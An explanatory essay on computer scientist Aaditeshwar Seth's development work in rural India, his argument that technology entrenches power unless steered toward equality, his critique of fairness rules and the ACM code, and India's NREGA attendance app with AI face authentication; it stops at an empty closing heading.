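# Aaditeshwar Seth on AI, power and development in India

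## Aaditeshwar Seth's work and his writing on AI

Aaditeshwar Seth is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi who builds software with poor rural communities in India. He works in information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), a field that uses phones, radio, the internet and data to improve the lives of poor people. He is also one of the field's critics. In a 2022 book and a series of papers on ethics, he argues that technology usually strengthens people who are already strong, even when its makers mean well, and that technologists should aim to do the reverse. He treats AI as one technology among many in this argument. Only one of his policy texts, a 2023 brief on climate, is mainly about AI.

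### Career and projects

Seth earned an engineering degree at IIT Kanpur and a doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada. At Waterloo he worked on low-cost ways to connect rural internet kiosks, including networks in which vehicles physically carry the data. He also worked on software that recommends messages based on how credible each reader would find them. He joined IIT Delhi in 2009 and that year co-founded Gram Vaani, a social enterprise that runs voice-based community media over ordinary phones.

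People can use a Gram Vaani service without a smartphone or the ability to read, because they call in to hear recordings and leave their own. In *Tech should be for empowerment, not exclusion*, an Indian Express interview (Kannaiah, 2025), Seth says people called about problems with government schemes and got verified information back, and that local leaders had to act once a complaint was public. Many of the complaints concerned NREGA, India's rural employment guarantee scheme. A 2005 law set up the scheme, which has paid for local works such as ponds and check dams (small barriers that hold back a stream).

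The research behind these services comes from Seth's group at IIT Delhi, Appropriate Computing Technologies for Development (ACT4D). Its students work on problems that arise in the field projects, and the projects use the results. ACT4D (2023) tells prospective students that its work is for citizens, meaning people with rights, rather than consumers, meaning people who can pay. The group argues that products for paying customers put them further ahead of everyone else, so it is better to design for the poor from the start than to adapt something made for the well-off. By its own count, ACT4D and partners such as Gram Vaani have reached several million people and more than 200 organisations, though these figures don't show how many benefited.

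Seth recalls on his home page that he began with a strong belief that letting people create and share information would set many things right. Running the platforms made him more critical. Programmes that worked failed to grow for lack of capital or policy support, and corruption reduced what they achieved. So the group began to study political economy, which looks at who owns, funds and controls something, who gains from it, and how that shapes what it does. Students traced links between companies and government, measured bias in press coverage of economic policy, and searched crop prices for signs of illegal hoarding. Seth has continued this work. VoxDev lists a May 2025 article by Seth on India's demonetisation of 2016, when the government cancelled most of the country's cash. Firms with political connections found it easier to get scarce credit afterwards, and they grew faster.

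Most of his research has since moved to the CoRE Stack ("Commoning for Resilience and Equality"), a set of open data and tools for rural land and water planning. (IIT Delhi's 2026 notice *Congratulations to CoRE Stack* gives the full name as "Community-Oriented Resource Empowerment".) Serious building began in 2023 and several pilots in 2024, according to CoRE Stack's own history, and some of Gram Vaani's engineers moved to a new body, the CommonsTech Foundation, to work on it full-time. Machine learning turns satellite images into maps of water, crops and forest. Villagers use the maps in an application called Commons Connect to decide where a pond or check dam should go and to submit a demand for it. The demand then needs approval from the panchayat, the elected village council.

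Seth calls the CoRE Stack a digital public infrastructure. The term covers shared digital systems, such as identity, payments or open data, on which public bodies and private firms build services. India's best-known example is Aadhaar, the national identity number, whose problems Seth discusses several times in his book. The CoRE Stack is infrastructure in the sense that outsiders can build on it. In a 2025 proposal for a talk to open-source programmers, Seth invited them to contribute their own datasets and write new applications.

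### The book and where its ideas come from

Seth wrote *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* (2022) for the people who design, build, manage and research technology. He chose them over governments for practical reasons. As a teacher, he wanted to persuade students that they could not leave their morality to regulators or markets. As a practitioner, he had found that a system needs steering for as long as it runs, and that technologists have to do it whether or not they want to.

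Seth's thesis is that technology tends to reinforce existing power unless people design, deploy and manage it to do the opposite. People with money, education or office get access to new tools more easily, or commission them for their own purposes, so a tool that nobody steers tends to reproduce the inequality around it. Seth wants technologists to commit to a specific goal he calls power-based equality, which means removing the unjust structures that let some groups dominate others. They must keep to that goal after the design stage through what he calls management, which is everything people do to run and correct a system once it has been designed and deployed. He argues that most of the surprises come at this stage, because no designer can model in advance the place where the system will run. In the preface to his book, he says that the book is not a criticism of technology, which he credits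 with a healthier and more connected world.

In his summary on IIT Delhi's website, Seth names the older sources for much of this. He takes the idea of appropriate technology from E. F. Schumacher, the economist who wrote *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). In Seth's digital version, it means systems that a community can use and manage for itself. He combines this with the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design and concludes that users should help both design and run a system, since only people who understand how it works can steer it away from harm. His idea of justice comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom the task of justice is to show how to remove the processes that produce structural injustice, which arises from the ordinary working of institutions and has no single culprit. Seth finds a similar argument in the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who puts it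 in terms of the freedoms people have. The strictest rule, that technologists should design only for the poor, comes from Tim Unwin, a geographer and one of the senior figures in ICT4D, who also wrote the book's foreword.

Seth draws on Marx, along with the Marxist writer Harry Braverman and the historian David Noble, to explain how technology comes to serve the powerful. Marx also gives him a reason for optimism. On Seth's reading, Marx held that good social relations grow out of making things of real use to others, without coercion and without treating people as instruments. Seth reasons that technologists, as workers, must want this too, and he expects them to see sooner or later that their present work denies it to them. Braverman and Noble documented actual workplaces and machines, but Seth's summary supports this forecast only with a reading of Marx and a strong personal conviction.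 It gives no evidence on how engineers behave when their financial interests conflict with this desire. Unwin writes in his friendly foreword that the book could change technologists' practices "if only they will listen".

### Which of his texts are about AI

Most current discussion of AI ethics goes by the name "responsible AI", which covers principles and practices, such as fairness, transparency and safety checks, meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Algorithmic fairness, the most technical part, involves measuring and reducing differences in how an automated system treats groups of people. Seth has worked on algorithmic fairness himself, and his publication list includes a paper with two co-authors, first presented in 2019, on fairness and diversity in the ranking of items on participatory media.

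His writing on ethics, however, is seldom about AI. The preface to the book lists artificial intelligence among hyped buzzwords, between digitization and the Internet of Things. The papers around the book are similarly broad. *The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2020) covers technology in general, as does a 2022 article on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. Other texts deal more narrowly with data systems and public digital infrastructure. They include a 2022 essay in The India Forum on digital public goods and a 2023 policy brief, written with six co-authors for the think tanks that advise the G20. Readers may well apply any of these texts to AI, but they would be extending what Seth wrote.

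Seth's technical papers use AI extensively, but few are about ethics. Since 2020 he and his colleagues have published on automatic question-answering over the phone, AI tools that help moderators of voice forums, speech recognition for regional varieties of Hindi, software that reads handwritten health cards, and classifying land cover from satellite images. He has spent years getting machine learning to work for people whom the industry has little commercial reason to serve.

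The text that brings ethics and AI together is Seth (2023), in *AI for Climate Action*, a brief for Digital Futures Lab, a research collective in Goa. It covers forests, groundwater and floods, and mostly describes what the methods can do. For floods, Seth suggests a graph neural network, a model that learns from connected points. Each point stands for part of a river basin, each link stands for a channel between two parts, and the model predicts how water will flow through the basin.

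The groundwater case is the closest to his own projects. A village wants to know where a new rainwater structure would do the most good. One classifier uses satellite images from across the year to identify which fields grow a single crop and which grow more. Another method determines which months an existing pond holds water. With both measurements for existing structures, a causal model can learn where a pond led to more cropping on nearby land, then estimate the effect of building one at a new site. Seth thinks this may pick sites better than the usual rules of thumb. He acknowledges that the approach is weak on seasonal ponds, because they are small, shallow and muddy, and look much like well-irrigated fields on medium-resolution images.

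Seth adds the condition that communities should use such predictions as aids in their own planning, and officials should not impose them from above. He then lists risks, from overstated accuracy to the concentration of power, and asks for stronger regulation, an alert civil society and participatory design. *Expert Briefs*, the project's summary page, describes the first of these as stronger regulation of AI systems. That is a fair summary but a little more specific than the brief itself, in which Seth criticises inadequate rules on transparency and accountability without detailing what better ones would contain. He closes by extending the lesson to technology "in general, not just AI".

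Seth believes that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft are already too powerful and have taken over the language of social good for their own purposes. He has links to two of these companies himself. His home page lists Google, along with Intel India, among his past supporters, and he signed a February 2026 message to colleagues, *CoRE stack is among the finalists in the AI for ALL challenge* (Seth, 2026), as "Microsoft Chair Professor".

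### His remarks on AI in 2025 and 2026

In a June 2025 interview, Kannaiah asked Seth how AI would affect ICT4D, and his short answer was fairly positive. He said AI can translate messages and help people communicate across languages, which is getting easier and would open systems like Gram Vaani to more people. When asked earlier for projects that had worked, he praised voice recognition and transcription for giving people with limited literacy a way to get information. But he said it is still hard to determine which information applies in which situation. He also said that a mobile phone does the same thing each time someone presses a button, whereas an AI system may produce misinformation, so its users need the critical thinking to question what they see. He concluded that AI has great potential and could help scale impact "if done right", but that it requires more awareness from users.

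That last point is in slight tension with the book, in which the people who build and run a system bear the first responsibility for avoiding harm. A farmer who calls a helpline for advice on a government scheme can't easily check the answer. One can reconcile the two positions by drawing on Schumacher. If users must understand a system before they can steer it, uncertain output makes that understanding both harder to gain and more necessary. Seth did not make this argument explicitly in the interview, which ran as edited excerpts.

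More of the 2026 material comes from Seth's project, the CoRE Stack, than from Seth himself. In February the CoRE Stack reached the top 20 of more than 1,350 entries in the AI for ALL challenge at India's global AI summit, but not the top ten. CoRE Stack's *Top-20 Finalists in the AI for ALL challenge* describes the work as applying machine learning and AI on the ground in "people-first ways". Later in the year CoRE Stack announced its place in a funded programme called AI for Climate Resilience, and published a report by Taru Jain on a Bangkok conference about "solidarity AI".

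An undated CoRE Stack post, *More Participation, Less "AI"*, puts less emphasis on the technology. Its title comes from Anuradha Ganapathy, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, who had visited villages that were trying out Commons Connect. The tool relies on machine learning for its figures on water stress or forest health, and Ganapathy describes local resource persons going through those figures with villagers and adapting them to local conditions. She kept looking for the AI and did not find it. People had little interest in how the algorithm worked and wanted to know whether the tool could support their claims to what they were owed and hold the village council to account. The post adopts her four-word description as a summary of the project's whole approach. It is unsigned, so it is evidence of the project's position and not a statement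 by Seth. It doesn't contradict the competition entry, since the project uses a good deal of machine learning and says so readily to juries and funders, but wants the planning meeting to matter more than the model in the village.

Neither the 2023 brief nor the 2025 interview discusses two subjects that dominate AI policy elsewhere: loss of control (the possibility that people become unable to correct or stop advanced AI systems) and the regulation of frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). No title in Seth's publication list suggests either subject, but the list stops in 2024, so this finding is provisional. We also can't infer from it what he thinks about these subjects. When he writes about large technology companies, he criticizes their computing power, their hold over regulators and their claim to be doing good.

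## Are fairness and do-no-harm rules enough?

Seth supports rules on fairness and safety but thinks they are too narrow. Most of them govern how a project behaves without addressing what it is for. They also apply mainly to design, while much of the harm from technology starts once people use it. Seth (2020), in *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, a talk at the University of Oslo, called building ethics into a design "useful but not sufficient". His argument covers technology in general, and he applies it to AI in a few short passages.

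### Ends and means

Seth distinguishes between a project's ends, which are its goals, and its means, which are the rules it follows in pursuing them. In the published summary of his book, he complains that many projects leave their ends vague and adopt general ethics statements about means, such as a promise to do no harm. He compares such projects to a ship without a compass, which may end up somewhere undesirable.

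*The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (Seth, 2020) gives the example of a mobile-money company whose less experienced customers are losing money to fraud. Some of its staff want to teach customers about fraud, others want software that detects it, and others would let customers learn from experience. A rule against doing harm doesn't clearly tell the company what to do, because the company isn't committing the fraud. Seth thinks the staff need to agree on a deeper value, such as equality or human rights, before they can choose.

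Gram Vaani faced a similar choice with Mobile Vaani, its voice platform for villages in north and central India. Young men who already use technology are the cheapest to recruit. In the Oslo talk, Seth showed that recruiting a user cost 35 rupees or less at 17 of 20 local volunteer clubs and more than 50 rupees at the other three. A company could sign up only the cheapest users without breaking any rule on privacy or consent, but most women and less literate people would miss out. Gram Vaani paid for volunteers to find them because including them was part of the platform's purpose.

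Seth (2023) makes the same criticism of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ethics code in *What's Missing in the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*. His publication list gives an earlier, more exact title for the paper, which begins *The Missing Clarity Between Ends and Means*.

The criticism is only partly right, because the Code does have a goal. ACM (2017) opened a late draft by stating that computing professionals "must always support the public good", and in the final text ACM (2018) made the public good the primary consideration. There, ACM also came close to Seth's own concern by asking professionals to give priority to less advantaged groups when interests conflict, and to avoid building systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people".

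But ACM deliberately left the public good undefined. Members had asked for definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM that they had refused because social values change and because professionals should practise their own ethical judgment. They had based the priority for disadvantaged groups on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The Code asks for much less than Rawls did. An engineer who builds an investment app for rich customers may see no conflict between their interests and anyone else's, so the priority for the disadvantaged never applies, even if the app puts those customers further ahead.

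### Power-based equality

Seth proposes power-based equality as the goal, and what it requires depends on what he means by power. Seth (2019), in *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects*, defines power as an actor's ability to go on influencing its environment according to its will. The definition emphasizes continuing influence. An official who decides one case has some influence, but an official whose decisions nobody can appeal can keep deciding cases the same way.

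Treating everyone equally may leave this kind of power in place, since some people can get more out of the same tool than others. Some writers on design suggest that designers imagine they don't know which user they will be, an idea that also comes from Rawls. Seth replies, following Amartya Sen, that designers who ignore who the users are will also overlook the extra help the worst off need to catch up.

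In the same paper Seth proposes a way to check a project for power-based equality. The project team draws a diagram of the actors, which can be people, organisations or pieces of software. It adds the resources each actor has, such as information or know-how, what the actors do for one another, and the rules that decide whether each activity goes ahead. The team then looks for three warning signs:

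- a few actors make most of the decisions
- some actors have far more resources than others
- weaker actors have no way to check stronger ones, for example by appealing or going to the media.

Seth's example is the Aadhaar identity system. In his diagram, a person can get a service only by passing a single authentication step, and people with less know-how are more likely to get stuck there. He contrasts this with a second diagram in which community groups can also help people get the service, so one failure doesn't shut anyone out.

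The paper is about digital projects in general, but Seth says its argument applies equally to algorithms and AI. He would give power to a technology only when doing so reduces inequality of power overall, including inequality between the technology's owners and its users. For software that uses satellite images and other large datasets to advise farmers, this means explaining the advice and letting the farmers decide.

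### Why good design is not enough

Seth thinks that even a team with the right goal can't secure it through design alone, because users and local politics will surprise the team. His evidence comes mainly from Mobile Vaani. In *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019), an earlier paper with the same title as the Oslo talk, Seth describes an attempt to pay users for teaching others how to use the service. Some users claimed to have trained people whose phone numbers they had actually got from mobile shops and spam databases.

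Gram Vaani turned to local volunteers instead, but this created other problems. Several came from human rights groups and cared most about local government, so they discouraged people from recording folk songs and poetry. Some volunteers recorded messages for less educated users rather than helping them speak for themselves. One club fell into conflict after electing a lower-class volunteer as its coordinator.

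The team learned about such problems from complaints that people recorded on the platform or made during field visits. It changed how it chose and trained volunteers, and recruited them from more classes and castes. Seth reports that such incidents then became rare, but that the gap between men and women remained. Most volunteers were men. An all-women club reached few users because its members couldn't travel freely. Meetings of women's self-help groups worked better, but groups of very poor women met irregularly because members were busy working or had migrated for work.

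Seth concludes that managing a technology requires regular feedback, a working complaints process and checks on who is being left out. In a short passage on AI, he says teams must also fix gaps in the data, retrain models so they keep meeting fairness targets, and let people appeal decisions.

The evidence comes from one platform, described by one of the people who ran it. It is enough to show that good intentions and careful design can fail to prevent harm, which Seth says is not a new point, but it is weaker evidence that Gram Vaani's remedies would work elsewhere. Seth warned in 2019 that his examples were all platforms on which people share content, and that the argument might not easily apply to other technologies.

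The ACM Code is also stronger on management than on ends. It requires professionals to undo or reduce unintended harm, and calls for frequent reassessment of systems whose risks are hard to predict and for a way to redress grievances. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* highlights another principle, that leaders should take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure, since people may come to use them in ways nobody intended. Someone who followed these principles would already be doing much of what Seth calls management.

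An AI system can make mistakes at the same rate in two groups and still leave one group worse off, if its members have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. In a made-up example, 1,000 eligible people from each of two groups apply for a government benefit, and a classifier decides who gets it. The classifier wrongly rejects 50 people, or 5%, in each group, so it passes a test that compares these error rates. In the first group, 40 of the 50 get the mistake corrected, perhaps because they live near the office or know someone who works there. In the second group, only five do. This leaves 10 eligible people without the benefit in the first group and 45 in the second.

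### The case for fairness measures

A defender of fairness measures could reply that the difference between 10 and 45 is itself a fairness measure. An auditor who counted the errors after appeals would find it without a theory of power. On this view, auditors should test the whole process as well as the classifier.

Fairness measures also have advantages that power-based equality lacks. Two auditors who use the same data and the same definition should get the same answer. This makes the measures suitable for legislation. New York City, for example, requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias. Fairness measures catch real discrimination too. Seth cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which found that among those who did not reoffend, the software had mislabelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice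 as often as white defendants.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of a fairness measure is that people can support it without sharing a political goal. A socialist and a free-market liberal can agree that a benefits office shouldn't reject eligible people more often because of their caste. They are much less likely to agree on which structures of Indian society are unjust, and a court would struggle to decide whether a company had done enough to remove them.

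Seth answers that fairness measures are political too, because someone has to choose whether to compare individuals or groups, and whether to stop at preventing discrimination or try to improve results for the worst off. This is true, but these are smaller choices, since a legislature can define fairness for hiring without agreeing on what all technology is for.

Seth uses such measures in his own work. He, Muskaan and M. P. Dhaliwal developed a ranking algorithm for community media, which they presented in 2019 and 2021. Mobile Vaani plays its messages one after another over the phone, so messages far down the list may go unheard. Moderators had been compiling lists by hand so that each one covered several sides of a topic. The algorithm produces lists that satisfy a policy set by the platform's managers, with diversity in the short term and fairness over the longer term. Seth says he wanted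 a diversity of viewpoints even if it left users somewhat less satisfied.

The Oslo talk's figures on coverage of a strike by para-teachers, who work in schools on contract, illustrate the variety the platform's editors wanted. On Mobile Vaani, 34% of the content called for government action, 22% described problems the strike was causing, 21% defended the strikers' cause and 8% disputed it. In the mass media, more than half of the coverage fell into a single category. The comparison suggests that Mobile Vaani's listeners heard a wider range of opinion, but it doesn't show whether the strikers or the parents gained any power as a result.

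### Fairness in India and equality between people

Someone also has to decide which groups a fairness measure should compare. ACM's 2018 list of grounds for discrimination includes race, religion, nationality and labour union membership, but not caste, though it ends with "any other inappropriate factor". *ACM and Caste* (2026) argues that ACM should explicitly recognise and prohibit caste discrimination, which is common in the technology industry and affects what it makes.

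*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, draws on 36 interviews and an analysis of how organisations use AI in India. They found that standard fairness methods rest on Western assumptions that often fail in India. Data can be unreliable for social and economic reasons, developers seem to hold themselves to lower standards there, and many people trust AI too readily. They concluded that adapting a fairness model to Indian groups could be window dressing if the communities affected remain far removed from the people who build it.

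Seth's experience supports the point about data. Many women in Mobile Vaani's villages share a phone with their family, so a developer would learn little about them from a record of who owns or uses a phone. He also agrees that a better model isn't enough unless the people it affects gain more power. But Sambasivan and colleagues write about AI and want to rebuild algorithmic fairness to include this wider work, whereas Seth writes about all technology and treats algorithmic fairness as one part of design, which should serve a separate goal.

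That goal is close to relational equality, the subject of a 2025 paper by Kong. Relational equality is the idea that people are equal when they relate to one another as equals, so a fair distribution of goods isn't enough if some people can still dominate others. Even a good audit of the benefits system could miss this kind of inequality. Suppose 40 people in the second group also got their mistakes corrected, but each had to beg a local official for a favour. The numbers would now be equal, but the official would still have power over them. Both Seth and a relational egalitarian would object. Relational equality is also about status and respect, which people can lack even when nobody controls them. Seth concentrates on control, and says more about what the people who run a system should do about it.

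### Who decides, and how to measure progress

Seth doesn't fully explain who should decide which structures are unjust. In the 2019 paper on ethical foundations, he says he isn't prescribing any particular ethical system and accepts that politics may govern the choice. Yet he also presents power-based equality as a universal value that every project team should adopt. These positions are consistent only if people with different politics can agree on what counts as unjust domination, and often they can't. For example, one person may think farmers need protection from traders, while another thinks both need protection from the state.

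A clear goal can also lead people to override others. The volunteers who discouraged folk songs had the worthy goal of holding local government to account, but they pursued it at the expense of what other villagers wanted to say. Gram Vaani's team corrected them by insisting on a plurality of voices. Here a rule about means protected people from someone else's idea of the goal, so Seth's approach needs such rules as much as it needs a goal.

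The correction also came from the team. Seth acknowledges that Mobile Vaani took most of its decisions without consulting users, although it studied their needs and collected feedback. He argues that full participation isn't practical for large platforms under commercial pressure to grow, so more responsibility falls on their managers. But this leaves a small group of technologists to decide what is unjust for everyone else, and the concentration of decisions in a few hands is one of the warning signs in his own diagram.

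Measuring progress is also hard. Seth intends his diagrams for comparing one version of a project with another, at first by judgment and perhaps later with numbers. They work well when the signs all agree, but the Mobile Vaani case shows that the signs can conflict. The platform gave villagers a new way to pressure officials. It also reached men more easily than women, so it may have widened the gap between them. Its central team kept control of moderation for more than six years because volunteers had little time and poor internet access. Seth gives no method for weighing a gain in one relationship against a loss in another.

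In a phone survey of several hundred Mobile Vaani users, 64% said they had become more able to deal with local government problems themselves, and 84% said volunteers had given them strong support. These results are encouraging, but the survey covered only people who used the service. It doesn't show whether officials had lost any power over villagers, or whether people who never called had fallen further behind.

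A more modest version of Seth's goal would be easier to test. A benefits office could record how many wrongly rejected people in each group get the decision reversed, how long that takes, and whether they needed a personal favour. A law could require the office to keep these figures, and an auditor could check them. Power-based equality would then mainly guide what the auditor looks for, and people who reject it as a political goal could still accept the audit.

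## How AI and data systems can take power from poor communities

In his 2023 climate brief, Seth names four ways AI could weaken rural communities. His book, which covers all technology, explains why the people who build such systems may let this happen. Most of his Indian examples are ordinary data systems without AI. One of them, the attendance app for the rural employment scheme, was given AI face recognition after he described it and is now the best available test of his argument.

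### Four risks of AI in villages

Seth's brief first discusses exaggerated claims about how accurate models are. He points out that a model of groundwater or forest growth is only as good as the variables its makers choose and the data they can find. Politicians and companies who gain from a project have a reason to overstate the model's accuracy, and weak rules on transparency and accountability let them deploy technology that works poorly.

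Even an accurate model can do harm if officials use it for top-down planning. A government department that used AI to decide where to restore forest or recharge groundwater might lack the local knowledge to catch the model's mistakes, and bureaucrats would gain power over the decision. Seth thinks villages could lose some of the say in such decisions that social movements spent decades winning for them. Besides persuading the council, a villager would have to show that a satellite map was wrong.

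Technology solutionism, the belief that technology can solve a social problem by itself, makes this kind of planning attractive. Seth argues that it suits technocrats because it confirms that they matter, and that it helps them ally with politicians and bureaucrats who want more central control. He writes that such approaches often fail, and that they dispossess people while large technology companies profit. He says experience has "validated" this "time and again", but cites no study of how often such approaches fail.

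The brief also repeats his research group's objection to products for paying customers. The group's tools are meant for whole landscapes, but agricultural start-ups are selling the same techniques to individual farmers who can afford them. Seth compares this to the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding seeds to India starting in the 1960s. The seeds needed fertiliser, so the larger and richer farmers who could buy it gained much more.

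The comparison is useful but imperfect. Bigger harvests also helped poor people who buy their food, so a technology can widen the gap between farmers and still leave many of the poor better off. Copying software costs much less than producing fertiliser, and a government could give every farmer the same advice for little more than it costs to advise a few. But advice to plant a second crop is little use to a farmer without the water to grow it, so free software would reduce the advantage of richer farmers without removing it.

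### Pressures on technologists

Seth argues in his book that technologists with good intentions build harmful systems because companies pursue profit and states pursue social control, often together, and these aims shape daily work inside an organisation. Managers reward engineers for raising profits and seldom for doing good or avoiding harm. Seth told Kannaiah that some newcomers to development work may count users and do anything to increase the number. He would rather they counted how many government schemes their tool made accessible.

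Organisations also divide up responsibility. One team may design a form while another runs the database, and neither meets the people the system excludes. Seth calls such divisions "moral buffers", because they let each team feel that someone else is responsible for the harm.

Centralised systems also make surveillance easier. Seth thinks that the worst of them exist to limit people's freedom, and that even the best make many errors and often lack a working complaints process. These concerns also apply to AI, because someone has to collect the central records a model is trained on.

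### Health data and carbon payments

Seth's clearest example of data serving the wrong people is a public health project in which village health and childcare workers recorded vaccine schedules, stocks and shortfalls. Managers used the data to monitor performance and plan, but the workers didn't get it back in a form that helped them or their communities. A health worker could have used it to phone families before a vaccination day or to work out how many doses to bring. Instead she had more reporting to do. The example shows that a system can collect correct data without helping the people who supply it. Seth doesn't describe any AI in this project. He also doesn't name the project, so readers can't check how common the problem was.

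The carbon project in the state of Haryana is better documented, since Seth takes it from a 2020 article by Aggarwal and Brockington in the journal Land Use Policy. The project was supposed to compensate small farmers for turning their land over to trees, but it didn't pay them fairly or on time, and poor farmers became poorer. Seth discusses the project in a brief about AI, but he doesn't attribute its failure to AI. He suggests that satellite tools could help people monitor such projects, and that strong local institutions are needed to raise problems early. Even a perfect map of the trees wouldn't ensure that the buyer paid, though it would help a farmer prove that he had met the agreement.

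Seth isn't against carbon markets in principle. He told Kannaiah that communities that restore their water tables might one day earn credits for it.

### The attendance app

In the same interview, Seth described two faults in how NREGA recorded work. Photo uploads often failed where the network was poor, which delayed people's pay. The system also expected workers to log attendance at fixed hours, which he said hurt women especially, because jobs such as digging pits for mango trees may need flexible timings. He said the government had introduced the technology to prevent corruption, but it had made the scheme rigid. He did not mention AI, and both faults can occur without it.

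The Ministry of Rural Development (2026) replaced NREGA with the VB-G RAM G Act on 1 July 2026. The new Act guarantees rural households 125 days of unskilled paid work, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), compared with 100 days under NREGA. The attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, remains in place.

Before the repeal, the government had added identity checks. LibTech India (2025), a non-profit research group, distinguishes between e-KYC, which a worker completes once to renew a registration, and face authentication, which the app carries out every day. The Wire describes a man who had worked on the scheme for more than a decade and had completed e-KYC, but lost three days' work because the app couldn't match his face to the stored image.

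Several figures suggest that such problems are widespread. Scroll's *27 lakh MGNREGA workers deleted between October 10 and November 14* reported that officials removed nearly 2.7 million workers from the database in those five weeks of 2025, during the e-KYC drive, and added only 1.05 million. Some of the removed names may have been duplicates or people who had died. In May the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha (2026), which campaigns on the scheme, released LibTech India's analysis of official data for 2025–26. It found that 45.4% of all registered workers, or about 116 million people, had not completed e-KYC. The Wire describes a group of similar size as already excluded from work, but many people on the register no longer seek work through the scheme. Among active workers, the share was 9.5%, or about 9.5 million people, which is a better estimate of how many people the rule could hurt.

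Figures for Andhra Pradesh are harder to interpret. Deccan Chronicle, using LibTech India's data, reported that workdays fell by 44.7% in NTR district and 31.3% in Chittoor, but rose by more than 4% in Nellore and Visakhapatnam. All four districts had the same e-KYC rule, so either local officials applied it very differently or something else, such as funding or the weather, also affected how much work there was.

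LibTech India's field visits provide more direct evidence. In some places, workers who couldn't complete e-KYC or face verification were denied work (LibTech India, 2026). Verification required a working device, a connection, a usable photograph and trained staff, and people who had migrated for work could miss the verification drive. The researchers warn that an incomplete check may therefore be no indication of whether someone is eligible.

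Before deleting any worker's name, officials were supposed to publish a draft list 30 days ahead, send individual notices, hear objections and let the village assembly examine the names. Workers then had 90 days to appeal. But The Wire points out that the steps before deletion take at least 45 to 60 days, while the e-KYC drive allowed 30, and that the app immediately blocked attendance for anyone whose e-KYC was incomplete. A worker could therefore lose wages while waiting for an appeal.

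### Fraud and the move to AI

The government was responding to a real problem. Officials found more than 200,000 cases of duplicate photographs in one district of Rajasthan, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). Face authentication didn't stop the cheating either. According to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language report *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026), it was introduced in March 2026, and people got round it by photographing pictures of workers instead of the workers themselves.

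On 23 October 2026 the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched an upgraded app. IIT Madras helped to develop it, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026). AI compares the worker's face with the record, and the app checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Another AI system looks for reused photographs. When it flags an entry, officials hold back the wage list until someone has verified it.

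The upgrade also addresses some of the earlier complaints. Supervisors can record attendance offline where there is no signal, and Andhrajyothy reports exemptions from the AI check for older and disabled workers and for cases where the technology fails. These changes improve on the system Seth described, but neither newspaper mentions a change to the fixed hours. Andhrajyothy also reports that a suspected fake entry automatically stops funds for that piece of work until someone corrects the entry. If so, honest workers may have their pay delayed by a photograph of somebody else.

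The Avenue Mail's *Congress slams BJP over MGNREGA attendance scam* (2026) reported that, less than two weeks after the launch, the opposition Congress party complained of fake attendance through cloned copies of the app in Uttar Pradesh. The charge comes from a political rival, and any fraud may have happened before the upgrade, but it fits Seth's warning about solutionism. Supervisors who profit from false attendance will look for a way around each new check, while honest workers have to pass them all.

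Face recognition also involves a choice between errors. The software scores how closely two images match, and somebody sets the score that counts as a pass. A stricter setting stops more impostors but turns away more genuine workers. IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) gives official figures of about 317 million days of work by 24 September and an average daily wage of 283 rupees. If, as an illustration, the app wrongly refused one day's attendance for every hundred it recorded, workers would have lost about 3.2 million days and 900 million rupees in wages in under three months. A published figure for the real error rate would help settle much of the dispute.

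Women's participation was 61.65% in the same official figures, so the system hasn't driven women out of the scheme. But Seth's complaint was that women lost a day's pay if they came at the wrong hour, and the participation rate doesn't measure how many did.

### The missing public in digital public goods

Seth had made a broader version of this argument in an essay for The India Forum, *Bringing back the ‘Public’ in Digital Public Goods* (2022). Digital public goods are software, datasets or machine learning models that anyone can use and that are meant for public welfare. Seth says that "public" should mean that everyone can get access and that people have democratically agreed on the purpose. He argues that Aadhaar and the India Stack, a set of digital systems built around it, often meet neither condition. He writes of "publics" in the plural, because a system that works for most citizens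 may shut out a particular group.

His main example is the choice between inclusion errors, which give a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it, and exclusion errors, which refuse it to someone who is. Aadhaar checks are meant to reduce inclusion errors, but they cause exclusion errors, for instance when a fingerprint doesn't match or a clerk has misspelt a name. Seth asks which public wanted that trade-off. He also doubts the assumption behind it, that most of the missing money goes to people with false identities. An identity check can't stop an official from demanding a bribe from a genuine worker.

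The India Stack's identity checks made it easier for companies to lend to poor people. Seth accepts that these loans may be safer in some ways than informal credit, but he says they also exposed borrowers to distant companies seeking quick profits. He thinks many communities would have put other things first, such as fair crop insurance or better planning of land and water. He would also have used Aadhaar to identify people who aren't getting their benefits, and to let people track what they are owed and get complaints answered by a fixed date. *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure*, a 2023 policy brief by Seth, Vitagliano and colleagues, adds that principles such as open source and privacy by design don't guarantee good results.

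Seth's argument is weakest in its confidence in communities. He says the public should set the goals, but he predicts what people would choose himself and reports no survey or vote. Villages also have elites, and he told Kannaiah that local power already affects where NREGA ponds and dams go. Moving a decision from Delhi to the village may therefore hand it to the largest landowner. Seth wants institutions that listen to weaker groups, but a central rule may sometimes protect a poor family better than its neighbours would.

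### The case for India's approach

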